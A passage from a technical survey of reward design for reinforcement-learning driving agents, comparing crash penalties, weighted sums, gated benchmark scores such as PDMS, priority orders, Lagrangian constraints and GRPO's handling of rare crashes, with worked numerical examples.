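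Both tests add up rewards without discounting, although most of the papers used discounting in training, which can greatly lower the crash risk an agent will accept. Suppose the delivery van is halfway along the 5 km trip and the crash penalty is the original 100. Stopping behind the van for good keeps the 25 points already earned, while passing leads to 60 points if it succeeds and −75 if the car crashes, so passing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a crash is below 26 percent. With *DriveZero*'s discount factor of 0.99, at five steps a second and a speed of 10 m/s, all the progress still to come is worth only about 2 points, but a crash two seconds away still subtracts about 90. The acceptable risk then falls to about 2 percent.

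The same discounting has the opposite effect when the scores are calculated from the start of the trip. The crash is more than four minutes away, so its penalty shrinks to almost nothing and the drive that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked. A designer should calculate the scores with the discount factor used in training, both at the start and at the moment of a risky decision.

Software can do some of this checking. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as a state machine with separate counters for safety, comfort and progress. A verification tool then searches for driving sequences that break a stated rule, such as the rule that nothing may make up for the safety reward lost in a collision. Any counterexample shows the designer a flaw in the reward before training begins.

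### The same arithmetic on newer rewards

No later survey seems to have repeated the two tests, but several recent papers report enough of their weights to run a rough version, and the results are not much better.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated road users with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 0.75 for each collision. A crash that ends the trip scores below parking, so the reward passes the first test. Its indifference point is 1.25 trips per collision. However, a car in their simulator can continue after a collision. If it collides once and still reaches its goal, it gets 0.25, which is better than parking.

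The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* gives 25 points for arrival and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these numbers alone, driving scores the same as parking if the car hits a vehicle once every 0.9 trips, or a pedestrian or cyclist once every 1.1 trips. The car also earns rewards for speed and progress along the way, and once these exceed 10 points, a drive that ends in hitting another vehicle scores higher than parking. This calculation leaves out the separate limit on risk that safe reinforcement learning usually adds.

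*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from an earlier reward that subtracts 200 points for a collision and adds the car's speed in metres per second at every step. At the desired 8 m/s, the car earns back the penalty in 26 steps. The paper also subtracts 200 points for every step with a short time to collision, which makes the total penalty for most crashes much larger. Ten such steps followed by a crash lose the car 2,200 points, which take about 28 seconds to earn back at 8 m/s and ten steps a second.

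*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* varies the collision penalty on purpose. Each car earns 0.25 per waypoint and loses $C(1 + 0.1v)$ for a collision at speed $v$. The simulator draws $C$ at random between 0 and 1 for each car. At 10 m/s, the highest possible penalty equals the reward for eight waypoints. At that speed, a car with $C$ at 0.05 loses less than it gains from one waypoint, and it keeps driving after the crash. The researchers wanted a varied population of drivers, so they intended some of these cars to fail the test.

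A car trained with a small collision penalty can crash much less often than its reward allows. On 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.8 percent of the cars that Cornelisse and colleagues trained reached their goals and only 0.44 percent collided. If trips average 100 metres (they last nine seconds at most), that is about 23 km per collision, almost 200 times the distance at their reward's indifference point. Even a small penalty is enough to prevent most collisions, because the car can easily avoid them and still reach its goal. The size of the penalty matters when driving safely means making less progress, as it does behind the van.

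*BXRL* (2026) describes a training run in which the size of the crash penalty did matter. An agent in a highway simulator first learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane, and its survival rate rose from 4 percent to 85 percent over 4 million steps. It then learned to speed up, and although it hit other vehicles more often, the extra reward for speed outweighed the extra penalties. Anyone who stopped training at 4 million steps would have thought the reward weights were fine. This is only one run, and the researchers deliberately slowed the learning, but it is a good reason not to assume a trained policy will be safer than its reward requires.

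### Standing still under a heavy penalty

An agent trained with a penalty of 6 million from the start learns not to drive, because an untrained agent crashes constantly. If it crashes on half its trips, it loses an average of about 3 million points a trip, and it would lose nothing by staying parked. Even a fairly competent agent that crashes once in 1,000 trips loses nearly 6,000 points a trip. Staying parked is the correct choice under this penalty, but an agent that stops driving gets no more practice. Knox and colleagues raise this as an argument against their own test.

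The evidence that this happens in practice is weaker than it first looks. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared its system with fourteen other reward methods in CARLA. Two of the fourteen used only a collision penalty, and their agents averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, covered 4.7 and 14.8 metres per episode, and never completed a route. But neither reward had a progress term, so standing still was the best policy however long the agents trained. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a milder form of the same problem, in which a car rewarded only for avoiding collisions became too conservative. The paper's design also includes a reward for speed.

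Another baseline in the *DriveMind* comparison, ASAP-RL, is closer to the trap that Knox's team had in mind. Its reward function rewards progress and overtaking as well as safety, yet the agent averaged only 1.25 km/h and 28 metres, again with no completed routes. Wasif and colleagues describe it as driving "aggressively yet unsafely", which is hard to reconcile with such a low speed. They did not investigate why the agent barely moved, and the size of the penalty may have had nothing to do with it.

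Many designers deal with stagnation by penalising a stationary car. The 2024 reward with the 200-point collision penalty includes a constant −0.1 per step for this purpose. The weights in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) include 3.5 for unnecessary idling and a base penalty of 5 for a collision. If the idling penalty applies at every step, two steps of idling are penalised more than the base amount for a collision. Any penalty for staying parked also makes crashing less bad by comparison. In the 5 km example, taking 50 points from a parked car moves the indifference point from 8.75 km per collision to 3.6 km.

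A better approach is to start with a policy that can already drive, which developers have if they train a model by imitation before reinforcement learning. However, under the 6 million penalty, driving has a higher expected reward than not driving only if the policy crashes less than once in 100,000 trips, and a policy that crashes once in 1,000 trips is still far from that.

Knox and colleagues also propose raising the penalty during training, though they did not test this. The designer fixes the true penalty first, starts training with a much smaller one, and increases it as the driving improves. The agent finishes training on the true reward, so its best policy is unchanged. In the example, driving beats parking only while the penalty stays below about 60 times the number of trips per crash, which suggests a schedule for the increases. The penalty can be nearly 600 for an agent that crashes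 once in ten trips, and nearly 60,000 for one that crashes once in 1,000. If the penalty rises faster than this limit, parking becomes the better choice again and the agent may forget how to drive.

A third option, used in self-play research, is to train with many reward weights at once. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) give each simulated car its own random weights for collisions, comfort and the other terms, and include those weights in the policy's input. One network therefore learns both cautious and aggressive driving, and the developer can choose the collision weight after training. Cars with a low collision weight have an incentive to keep moving, so the network continues to get practice. This works only within the range of weights used in training, and a weight of 6 million is far outside that range for a policy trained with collision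 weights between 0 and 1.

GRPO usually rescales the scores within each group of attempts, which undoes much of the effect of a larger crash penalty. Some designers rank their goals or set hard limits instead of choosing a fixed trade-off between crashes and progress.

### Tuning until the behaviour looks right

Most designers set these weights by trial and error, including all eight teams that described their process to Knox's group. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward this way. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) similarly describes its collision penalty as "heuristically chosen" to be a strong disincentive.

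Suppose the car stands still when the crash penalty is 1,000, so the designer lowers the penalty to 100 and the car starts to move. The designer still thinks a crash is just as bad, but has changed the problem to suit one algorithm at one stage of its training. The new weights may work badly with other algorithms or at other stages. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train for longer once they have settled on a reward, and during that longer training an agent like the one in *BXRL* might discover that the reward for speed outweighs the penalty for crashing. Tuned weights also make comparisons between algorithms unfair, because they favour whichever algorithm the designer used for the tuning.

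Booth and colleagues measured how much the success of such rewards can depend on the learning algorithm and its discount factor. They used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at this task. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a nearly unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. Switching between learning algorithms also changed the ranking considerably in most cases.

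They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the same task. In 22 of the sessions, the submitted reward could be compared with others the person had tried. Fifteen of those 22 people had submitted a reward that did much worse than one they had dropped, under at least one standard algorithm. More than half of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in some layouts. This was one toy problem and most participants were students, so the percentages may not apply to teams that design rewards for driving. But driving is a much harder task to specify, and those teams can't compute the best policy to check their work.

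Many of these failures happened because most participants (83 percent) ranked the situations from worst to best and gave each a number to match, without considering how the numbers add up over time. One participant gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. A driving reward of −100 for a crash and +60 for each step at a good speed has the same flaw. At ten steps per second, driving at a good speed for 0.2 seconds adds more reward than a crash takes away.

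Tuning reward weights by trial and error is reasonable if the policy does well on good independent tests and will never train again. The reward is a tool for producing that policy, so it hardly matters whether the weights reflect anyone's values. This reasoning gives little support for reusing the weights with another algorithm, a longer run or a different city. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest treating a hand-tuned reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the scenes used for tuning. In unfamiliar scenes, their agent allows for other goals the designer may have had and plans cautiously.

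Language models can now write reward code, train a policy, read the results and revise the code. This speeds up trial and error but does not remove its faults. In 20 robot-hand tasks, *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) found that 21.2 percent of the rewards written by Eureka, a well-known system of this kind, gave no useful learning signal. Another 10.4 percent let the agent score highly while failing the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several of these systems and observed that later rounds mostly adjust coefficients, much as human designers do. In its tests with simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling. Two of the researchers watched videos of these nine policies and judged the movement unnatural in all of them.

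Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may freely tune a shaping reward, such as the temporary low crash penalty, if it is separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the method for solving the problem. A designer may also change the true reward when watching the car reveals something about what people want from it. If the car passes within 30 centimetres of a cyclist and the designer realises that the reward has no term for passing distance, adding one is a correction. Raising the crash penalty is also a correction if a calculation shows that the current one would make a collision every 9 km acceptable.

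## Combining the terms: weighted sums, gates, priority orders and constraints

If the reward adds its terms, enough progress can always offset a crash. Designers can also multiply terms, rank them, or maximise one while capping another. This choice can change which manoeuvre is best even when the terms stay the same. The stopped van can serve as a test case for each method, with the same figures as before. Waiting gains and risks nothing. Edging out gains 60 metres, with one crash in 10,000 attempts and three seconds at a short time to collision. Passing fast gains 200 metres, with one crash in 500 attempts and one second at a short time to collision.

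### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each term $r_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results:

$$R = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

Any training algorithm can use a weighted sum, because it produces a single number at every step. The return is the sum of each term's total over a drive, so a designer can record these totals and see which term most influences the behaviour. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained Gigaflow on a sum of nine terms, and the policy beat specialist systems on all three benchmarks, so a plain sum can produce good driving.

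In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) object that weights are hard to tune and that the right ones depend on context. A lane-keeping weight that suits an empty road may stop the car from ever passing the van.

Weighted sums also have a geometric limit. If we plot each manoeuvre as a point, with average progress on one axis and crash rate on the other, a crash penalty of $C$ makes the score progress minus $C$ times the crash rate. Points with the same score then lie on a straight line whose slope depends on $C$, and the best manoeuvre is the point that the highest-scoring line touches. That line can only touch the outer corners of the set of points, so if the set is not convex, meaning that it has a dent, no weights will select a point inside the dent.

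With the figures above, edging out is on a corner and scores highest for any crash penalty between about 74,000 and 600,000. If edging out instead crashes once in 1,000 attempts, which is still half the risk of passing fast, it beats waiting only when the penalty is below 60,000 and beats passing fast only when the penalty is above 140,000. Passing fast then scores highest below 100,000 and waiting scores highest above it, so a designer who thinks edging out is the sensible compromise can't get it by adjusting the penalty.

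This may not matter to a designer who cares only about averages. A car that waits 70 percent of the time and passes fast 30 percent of the time also averages 60 metres, with only 0.6 crashes per 1,000 attempts. That is better than edging out, and allowing such random mixtures always fills in the dent. But few people would want a car that chooses at random between blocking the road and passing fast, and Jaeger and colleagues note that developers usually switch off the randomness in a policy after training. No penalty makes the mixture the only best choice either. At a penalty of 100,000, waiting, passing fast and every mixture of the two all score zero.

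### Gates

A gate multiplies the rest of the score by zero, or by a fraction, when the car breaks a rule. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for PDMS:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for drivable-area compliance, and these are the two gates. TTC is 1 if the time to collision stays long enough, C is comfort, and EP (ego progress) is the share of the achievable distance that the car covers. The extended score, EPDMS, has four gates and five averaged terms:

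$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The new gates are driving-direction compliance (DDC) and traffic-light compliance (TLC). LK is lane keeping, and HC and EC both measure comfort. EPDMS also waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule.

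Time to collision (TTC) is a weighted term in both formulas, although Wang and colleagues call it a gate later in their paper. A path that fails the TTC test loses 42 of 100 points under PDMS and 31 under EPDMS. Because TTC and progress have equal weights, full progress exactly offsets a failed TTC test.

With a gate, nothing else in a drive can make up for a collision, so the designer doesn't need to decide how many metres of progress would offset a crash. However, training maximises the average score over many drives, and a crash removes only the score that one drive would have earned, so fairly small gains in other drives can make up for it. Take a planner with full marks on everything except progress, where it gets 80 percent. Its PDMS is 91.7. If it gains one percentage point of progress in every scene, it can have one extra crash in about 220 scenes without lowering its average score.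 At four seconds a scene, that is an extra crash every 15 minutes of driving.

A gate also treats all failures alike. A path that clips a parked car in the last half second can get the same zero as one that leads straight into oncoming traffic, so the score gives the agent no reason to prefer the milder failure.

Some scores use fractions as softer gates. The Driving Score in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark built on CARLA, multiplies route completion by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits a vehicle and finishes the route scores 60, which is higher than the 50 for a car that stops permanently behind a van at the halfway point.

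Wang and colleagues compared eight planners that had results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. SafeDrive had the best collision, road and TTC subscores and came third on PDMS, but it came fifth on the Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute this lower rank to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the Driving Score, so something else may explain the drop. Progress alone predicted the Driving Score much better than the collision subscore did (rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.45), although eight planners are too few for a firm conclusion.

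### Route completion as the only reward

The reward that Jaeger and colleagues designed for CaRL combines gates with early endings:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step $t$. Each factor $p_t$ falls below 1 while the car breaks its soft rule. If the factor for speeding were 0.5, a car that sped for a tenth of the route would earn 5 points there instead of 10. Factors for rules that an untrained agent will inevitably break, such as comfort, have to stay above zero, or the agent would never earn anything. A major infraction ends the drive, so the car earns nothing for the rest of the route. $T$ is a small extra penalty, 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise.

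This reward fails the parked-car test that Knox and colleagues proposed, because a car that crashes halfway scores 49 and a parked car scores 0. The penalty is small on purpose, because early in training a larger one could punish the agent for starting to drive. If the only alternative were to wait behind the van forever, an agent at the halfway point would accept a 98 percent chance of crashing. The agent also loses fewer points by crashing later in the route. With one percent left to drive, it loses 2 points.

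On the other hand, the reward gives no bonus for hurrying. If edging out and passing fast both lead to the destination, they differ only in the risk of a crash, and edging out scores higher because it is safer. Any urgency in Jaeger and colleagues' design comes from the discount factor.

The main evidence for this design comes from an experiment on batch size, the number of simulated steps that the algorithm uses for each update. Larger batches allow more simulators to run in parallel. The team trained the same kind of agent on Roach's reward, a sum of several terms, and on their own reward, and measured the Driving Score:

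| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (weighted sum) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, the agent trained on the summed reward stayed still on many routes, because a stationary car scores well on position and orientation. It had only begun to accelerate by the end of training. With the small batch, the summed reward did better than the simple one, because its dense terms give more guidance. The agent trained on the simple reward needed the extra data in each update to make up for the lack of those terms.

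The full CaRL system trained for 300 million steps and reached a Driving Score of 64, against 22 for Roach as originally trained. It hit other vehicles about a seventh as often. Most of the gap in score comes from scale, since the two rewards were only 4 points apart when each was used with a similar amount of data and whichever batch size worked better for it. The comparison can't show that multiplying reward terms is better than adding them, because CaRL's reward differs from Roach's in other ways too, such as having no target speed from a hand-written planner.

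The team had to change the reward for nuPlan because simulations there always last 15 seconds, so a car that finished its route early had no reason to keep driving safely. They added a constant bonus for every frame without a major infraction. A parked car can also receive this bonus, but the policy still scored 91.3 with recorded traffic and 90.6 with responsive traffic, so the bonus evidently did not stop it from driving.

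### Priority orders

With a priority order, the designer ranks the objectives and assigns no weights. The agent compares two actions on the most important objective and moves to the next objective only if they tie. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the order is safety (no collisions and no leaving the road), then risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. One action dominates another if it is better on some objective and worse only on lower-ranked ones.

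A priority order is easier to defend than a set of weights, because people can often agree that safety comes before comfort without agreeing on how many jolts are as bad as one collision. But a strict order considers a lower objective only when options tie on every higher one, and learned estimates almost never tie exactly. The top objective therefore decides almost every choice, and the agent may give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that such a car might stay where it is.

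Their solution is a tolerance. For each objective and action, the network predicts a range of possible returns, from unlucky to lucky, as a list of $K$ quantiles. The algorithm puts these on a common scale and builds an ideal profile from the best value that any action achieves at each quantile. An action's score is minus its average distance from that ideal:

$$\text{score}_i(a) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|\,Z_{i,k}(a) - \max_{a'} Z_{i,k}(a')\,\Big|$$

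Here, $Z_{i,k}(a)$ is the $k$-th quantile for objective $i$ after action $a$. If two scores differ by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, the actions count as tied and the algorithm compares them on the next objective. Otherwise, it drops the worse action. At least one action always remains, and if several do, the car picks one at random. Training uses the same filter, so the agent does not learn to value a future action that it would never be allowed to take.

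The team tested this in CARLA at three intersections that had no traffic lights and were not used in training. The weighted-sum agent used the same reward terms. Each cell below gives percentages of drives at traffic densities of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

| Agent | Arrived | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7 / 51.3 / 43.4 | 24.8 / 47.2 / 53.8 | 1.3 / 1.4 / 2.6 |
| Priority order, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3 / 58.0 / 45.5 | 21.7 / 40.3 / 51.2 | 1.8 / 1.6 / 3.2 |
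| Priority order, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6 / 67.9 / 63.7 | 17.5 / 31.4 / 35.3 | 1.0 / 0.5 / 0.7 |
| Tolerance 0.2, order absent in training | 81.6 / 64.6 / 61.2 | 13.6 / 27.7 / 33.5 | 2.2 / 3.2 / 1.3 |

The priority order with the tighter tolerance did clearly better than the weighted sum, and its results varied less between runs. Extra network capacity does not seem to explain this, because an ensemble with as many outputs as the priority agent did little better than the weighted sum. An agent that predicted each objective separately but averaged the predictions did worse.

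In the heaviest traffic, however, loosening the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.4 removed nearly all of the improvement. A designer who adopts a priority order therefore still has to tune a number, and its units are harder to interpret than points per crash. The priority agents also did worse than the weighted sum when the team replaced the quantile comparison with simpler summaries of risk. The weighted sum used one fixed set of weights, so a better-tuned sum might have closed some of the gap.

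In the last row of the table, 3 to 5 percent of drives do not appear in any of the three columns because the car did not arrive, crash or leave the road. Presumably it got stuck or ran out of time, a failure that strict priorities tend to produce. Applying the priority order during training almost eliminated these cases, but collisions rose by 2 to 4 points.

Tolerances can also let small losses add up, because a car makes several decisions a second and may give up a little safety for progress in each one.

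### Constraints and the self-adjusting penalty

The fourth approach is to maximise progress while keeping some cost, such as the crash rate, within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{progress}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{cost}}(\pi) \le d$$

$J$ is the average total over many drives with policy $\pi$. The designer chooses a tolerable crash rate and leaves the price of a crash to the algorithm. The usual method subtracts the excess cost from the progress, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ (lambda) called the Lagrange multiplier:

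$$L = J_{\text{progress}}(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_{\text{cost}}(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_{\text{cost}}(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The algorithm trains the policy to increase $L$, with $\lambda$ acting as an ordinary crash penalty. After each round, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the crash rate is over budget and lowers $\lambda$ if it is under budget. The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly $\lambda$ changes.

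Suppose the budget at the van is one crash per 1,000 attempts and $\eta$ is 10 million. $\lambda$ starts at zero, so the car passes fast and crashes twice per 1,000 attempts, which raises $\lambda$ by 10,000 a round. After eight rounds $\lambda$ reaches 80,000, and edging out becomes the better choice. Edging out is far under budget, so $\lambda$ drops to 71,000 and the car goes back to passing fast. From then on, $\lambda$ hovers around 74,000, the penalty at which the two manoeuvres score the same.

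The algorithm has found the weight that a designer would otherwise have had to guess. This weight also means that allowing one more crash per 10,000 attempts would increase average progress by about 7 metres.

The example also shows that a budget on the average allows reckless driving. Under the best policy within this budget, every car passes fast in 47 percent of attempts and edges out in the rest, gaining 126 metres on average. A crash budget is also hard to enforce when crashes are rare. At the budgeted rate, a batch of 1,000 attempts would often contain no crash, so $\lambda$ would change mostly by chance.

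Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, call such methods soft constraints and warn that they can still permit violations, especially early in training or when conditions differ from those in training. Hard constraints remove unsafe actions before the car can take them. Some systems formally verify each lane change, and others hand control to a separate planner when a predicted state looks risky. In one study that Yan and colleagues review, building hard constraints into the learning rule worked better than reward shaping or a Lagrange multiplier.

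At the van, a hard limit of one crash per 1,000 attempts for every manoeuvre would rule out passing fast. But the car would need an estimate of each manoeuvre's risk in advance, and the constraint is only as reliable as the model that predicts that risk. The system built by Yan's team reads the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator, but a car on the road has no such source for the position of a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

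### Three drives under the four rules

The table below scores the invented drives under each rule. The weighted sum uses the earlier penalties of 100,000 points per crash and 20 per hazardous second. For PDMS, both passing manoeuvres fail the TTC test, all three drives get full comfort marks, and progress is 0, 30 or 100 percent. CaRL's reward covers a whole trip, with the van at the halfway point and no soft penalties.

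| Rule | Wait | Edge out | Pass fast | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | −10 | −20 | Wait |
| Gate: PDMS | 58.3 | 29.2 | 58.2 | Wait, narrowly |
| Gate: CaRL | 50 | 99.99 | 99.90 | Edge out |
| Strict priority order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Wait |
| At most one crash per 1,000 | 0 m | 60 m | Over budget | Edge out |

PDMS is the only rule that ranks edging out last. Its TTC term is pass or fail, so edging out loses as many points as passing fast but earns fewer for progress. Waiting and passing fast score almost the same, because a perfect TTC mark is worth as much as perfect progress. A planner trained on this score could easily learn to do either.

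Under the strict order, waiting ranks better than edging out at every level above progress. A tolerance on crash risk alone would not get the car moving, because edging out also involves more hazardous seconds and takes the car out of its lane. The designer would also have to allow tolerances on hazardous seconds and lane departure before progress could affect the choice.

Under the constraint, the agent edges out because the budget covers only crashes. If the designer also allowed no more than two seconds at a short time to collision, the agent would wait. The choice under the weighted sum is just as sensitive to the size of the hazard penalty. Designers should make a table like this for a few awkward scenes before choosing a rule, since it takes a few minutes.

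### Progress that counts only after safety

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, combine a gate, a priority and a weighted sum in one reward. They start from a model with 4 billion parameters that has learned by imitation to turn a front-camera image into a four-second path. They run it on the training scenes and collect the paths that cause an at-fault collision or leave the road. For each failure, a program reads from the simulator when it happened and what went wrong. It then searches a bank of human paths for a similar one that would be safe in that scene. The model trains on these diagnoses and corrections, and GRPO follows, with this reward:

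$$R = 2F + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}F\right)S + \tfrac{1}{4}\,F\,P$$

$F$ is 1 if the path passes the collision, drivable-area and TTC tests, and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a safety score between 0 and 1. It is higher when the path stays further from obstacles, the road edge and a short time to collision, and when the first violation occurs later. $P$ is the PDMS progress subscore.

An unsafe path scores between 0 and 1 and a safe one between 2 and 2.75, so any safe path beats any unsafe one. $S$ gives a late, slight violation a higher score than an early, severe one, whereas an ordinary gate treats all failures alike. Among safe paths, the reward is a weighted sum in which the safety margins are worth up to 0.5 and progress, which counts only for these paths, is worth up to 0.25.

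To test their reward, Sun and colleagues took the model after the correction stage and trained one copy on PDMS and another on their reward. All figures are NAVSIM subscores out of 100.

| Training | No collision | On the road | TTC | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| PDMS as reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
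| Layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Training on PDMS raised progress by 5.2 points but worsened the collision and TTC subscores, as expected from the way a gate is calculated. The layered reward reached the same mean progress without those losses. It also led to a higher PDMS than training on PDMS did, perhaps because the graded safety score gave the model more to learn from.

The layered reward penalizes unsafe driving more heavily, relative to progress, than PDMS does. Under PDMS, one extra percentage point of progress in every scene offsets a failed TTC test in one scene in 100. Under the layered reward, where a failure lowers the score by about 2 points, the same progress offsets a failure in only about one scene in 800 (before GRPO rescales the scores). Any safe path scores higher than any unsafe one, but when scores are averaged across scenes, extra progress can still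 make up for some unsafe paths.

A further comparison suggests that the reward accounts for only part of the improvement. When the team skipped the correction stage and applied the layered reward directly to the imitation model, progress rose to 88.8, but the collision subscore fell from 98.6 to 97.8 and the TTC subscore from 95.4 to 94.1. So withholding the progress reward from unsafe paths does not by itself keep a planner safe. The differences are small, though, and each figure appears to come from a single training run.

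The layered reward can only enforce behaviour that its conditions cover. On the same scenes, the final model had an EPDMS of 89.4, close to the 89.7 of DriveFine, a rival planner. But it scored lower than DriveFine on driving direction (98.1 against 99.5) and lane keeping (94.4 against 97.7), neither of which has a term in the reward. The reward would also favour waiting behind the van, because both ways of passing fail the TTC test and so score at most 1.

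### Choosing the weights after training

Designers who can't settle on weights can postpone the choice by training one policy with many random sets of weights and giving it the current set as input. In Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew new weights for every simulated road user at the start of each episode. The collision penalty is $\alpha + 0.1v$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 3. The weight for crossing a stop line on red is between 0 and 1. Road users can't see each other's weights, so each has to cope with others who might run a light. For a long test in its own simulator, the team set $\alpha$ to 3 and the red-light weight to 1. With these settings, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts only 4 points, while each waypoint adds 1, yet the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Rowe and colleagues similarly fix their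 weights to a "careful-driver" setting after training.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, checked whether behaviour follows the weights. It reports that cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49 percent of the collisions between vehicles, although only about 19 percent of pairs would include such a car. Cars also drove at the offset from the lane centre that their input specified. But the weight for leaving the road made a difference only up to about 0.25, a quarter of its maximum. Above that, cars avoided the road edge equally well, so raising a weight past a certain point may not make a car safer.

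The Tartu team set all six weights to their maximum for its benchmark tests. In training, fewer than one simulated car in a million would have been assigned weights that were all within a tenth of their maximum, so the tests used a combination the policy had hardly ever been trained on.

Giving a policy the weights as inputs may also reduce performance. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), a policy with three weights as inputs scored 94.70 percent at reaching goals, while a similar policy with fixed weights scored 99.29 percent. The weight-conditioned policy was a baseline for the paper's own method, which also takes an extra input and scored 99.41 percent, so the drop is probably avoidable.

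Even when an agent is trained on many weights, each setting of the weighted sum still selects an outer corner of the achievable outcomes. If edging out lies in a dent between those corners, no setting will produce it.

Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, leave the choice of how to combine the terms until after training, which could avoid this. Their planner proposes a set of paths, predicts each PDMS subscore separately for every path, and picks the path with the best combined score. The user can change the weights in that score without retraining. Kirby and colleagues change only the weights, but the same predictions would also work with a priority order or a hard limit on collision risk. The planner can still only choose among the paths it proposes, and it learned to propose them by imitating human drivers. If none of those paths edges out from behind a van,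 the planner can't select one that does, however the scores are combined.

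## Checking that crashes and hazards produce a learning signal

A crash penalty of the right size can still teach the agent nothing. It affects training only when the agent crashes during practice, and its effect then depends on how much weight the algorithm gives that attempt relative to all the uneventful ones.

At the van, passing fast ends in a crash once in 500 attempts. If an update uses eight fast passes, the chance that at least one crashes is 1.6 percent, and with 32 it is 6.2 percent. A larger crash penalty does not change these odds. Updates without a crash contain only evidence that passing fast earns more reward. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the statistical problem. Training uses samples to estimate the *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the policy. When a few rare samples carry nearly all the information about safety, the estimate is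 right on average but varies so much that it can move the policy in the wrong direction.

### How GRPO weighs a single crash

GRPO gives each attempt in a group an *advantage*, which sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages it. The usual formula standardises the rewards, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth crashes and earns $-P$. The mean is $(7-P)/8$, so the crash lies $7(1+P)/8$ below it and each of the others lies $(1+P)/8$ above it. The standard deviation is

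$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{8}\left[7\left(\frac{1+P}{8}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{7(1+P)}{8}\right)^2\right]} = \frac{\sqrt{7}\,(1+P)}{8}$$

Dividing by it gives

$$A_{\text{crash}} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{7}} \approx 0.38$$

$P$ has cancelled out, so a penalty of 1 and a penalty of a million produce the same update. (Some software computes the standard deviation with 7 in place of the first 8, which gives −2.47 and 0.35, still without $P$.)

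The cancellation is exact only because the other seven attempts all scored the same. Suppose instead that three of the eight attempts edge out and earn 0.8, while the other five pass fast and earn 1 unless they crash.

| Group | Each edging out | Each safe fast pass | The crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | −1.29 | +0.77 | none |
| One crash, $P$ = 1 | +0.20 | +0.51 | −2.62 |
| One crash, $P$ = 100 | +0.37 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

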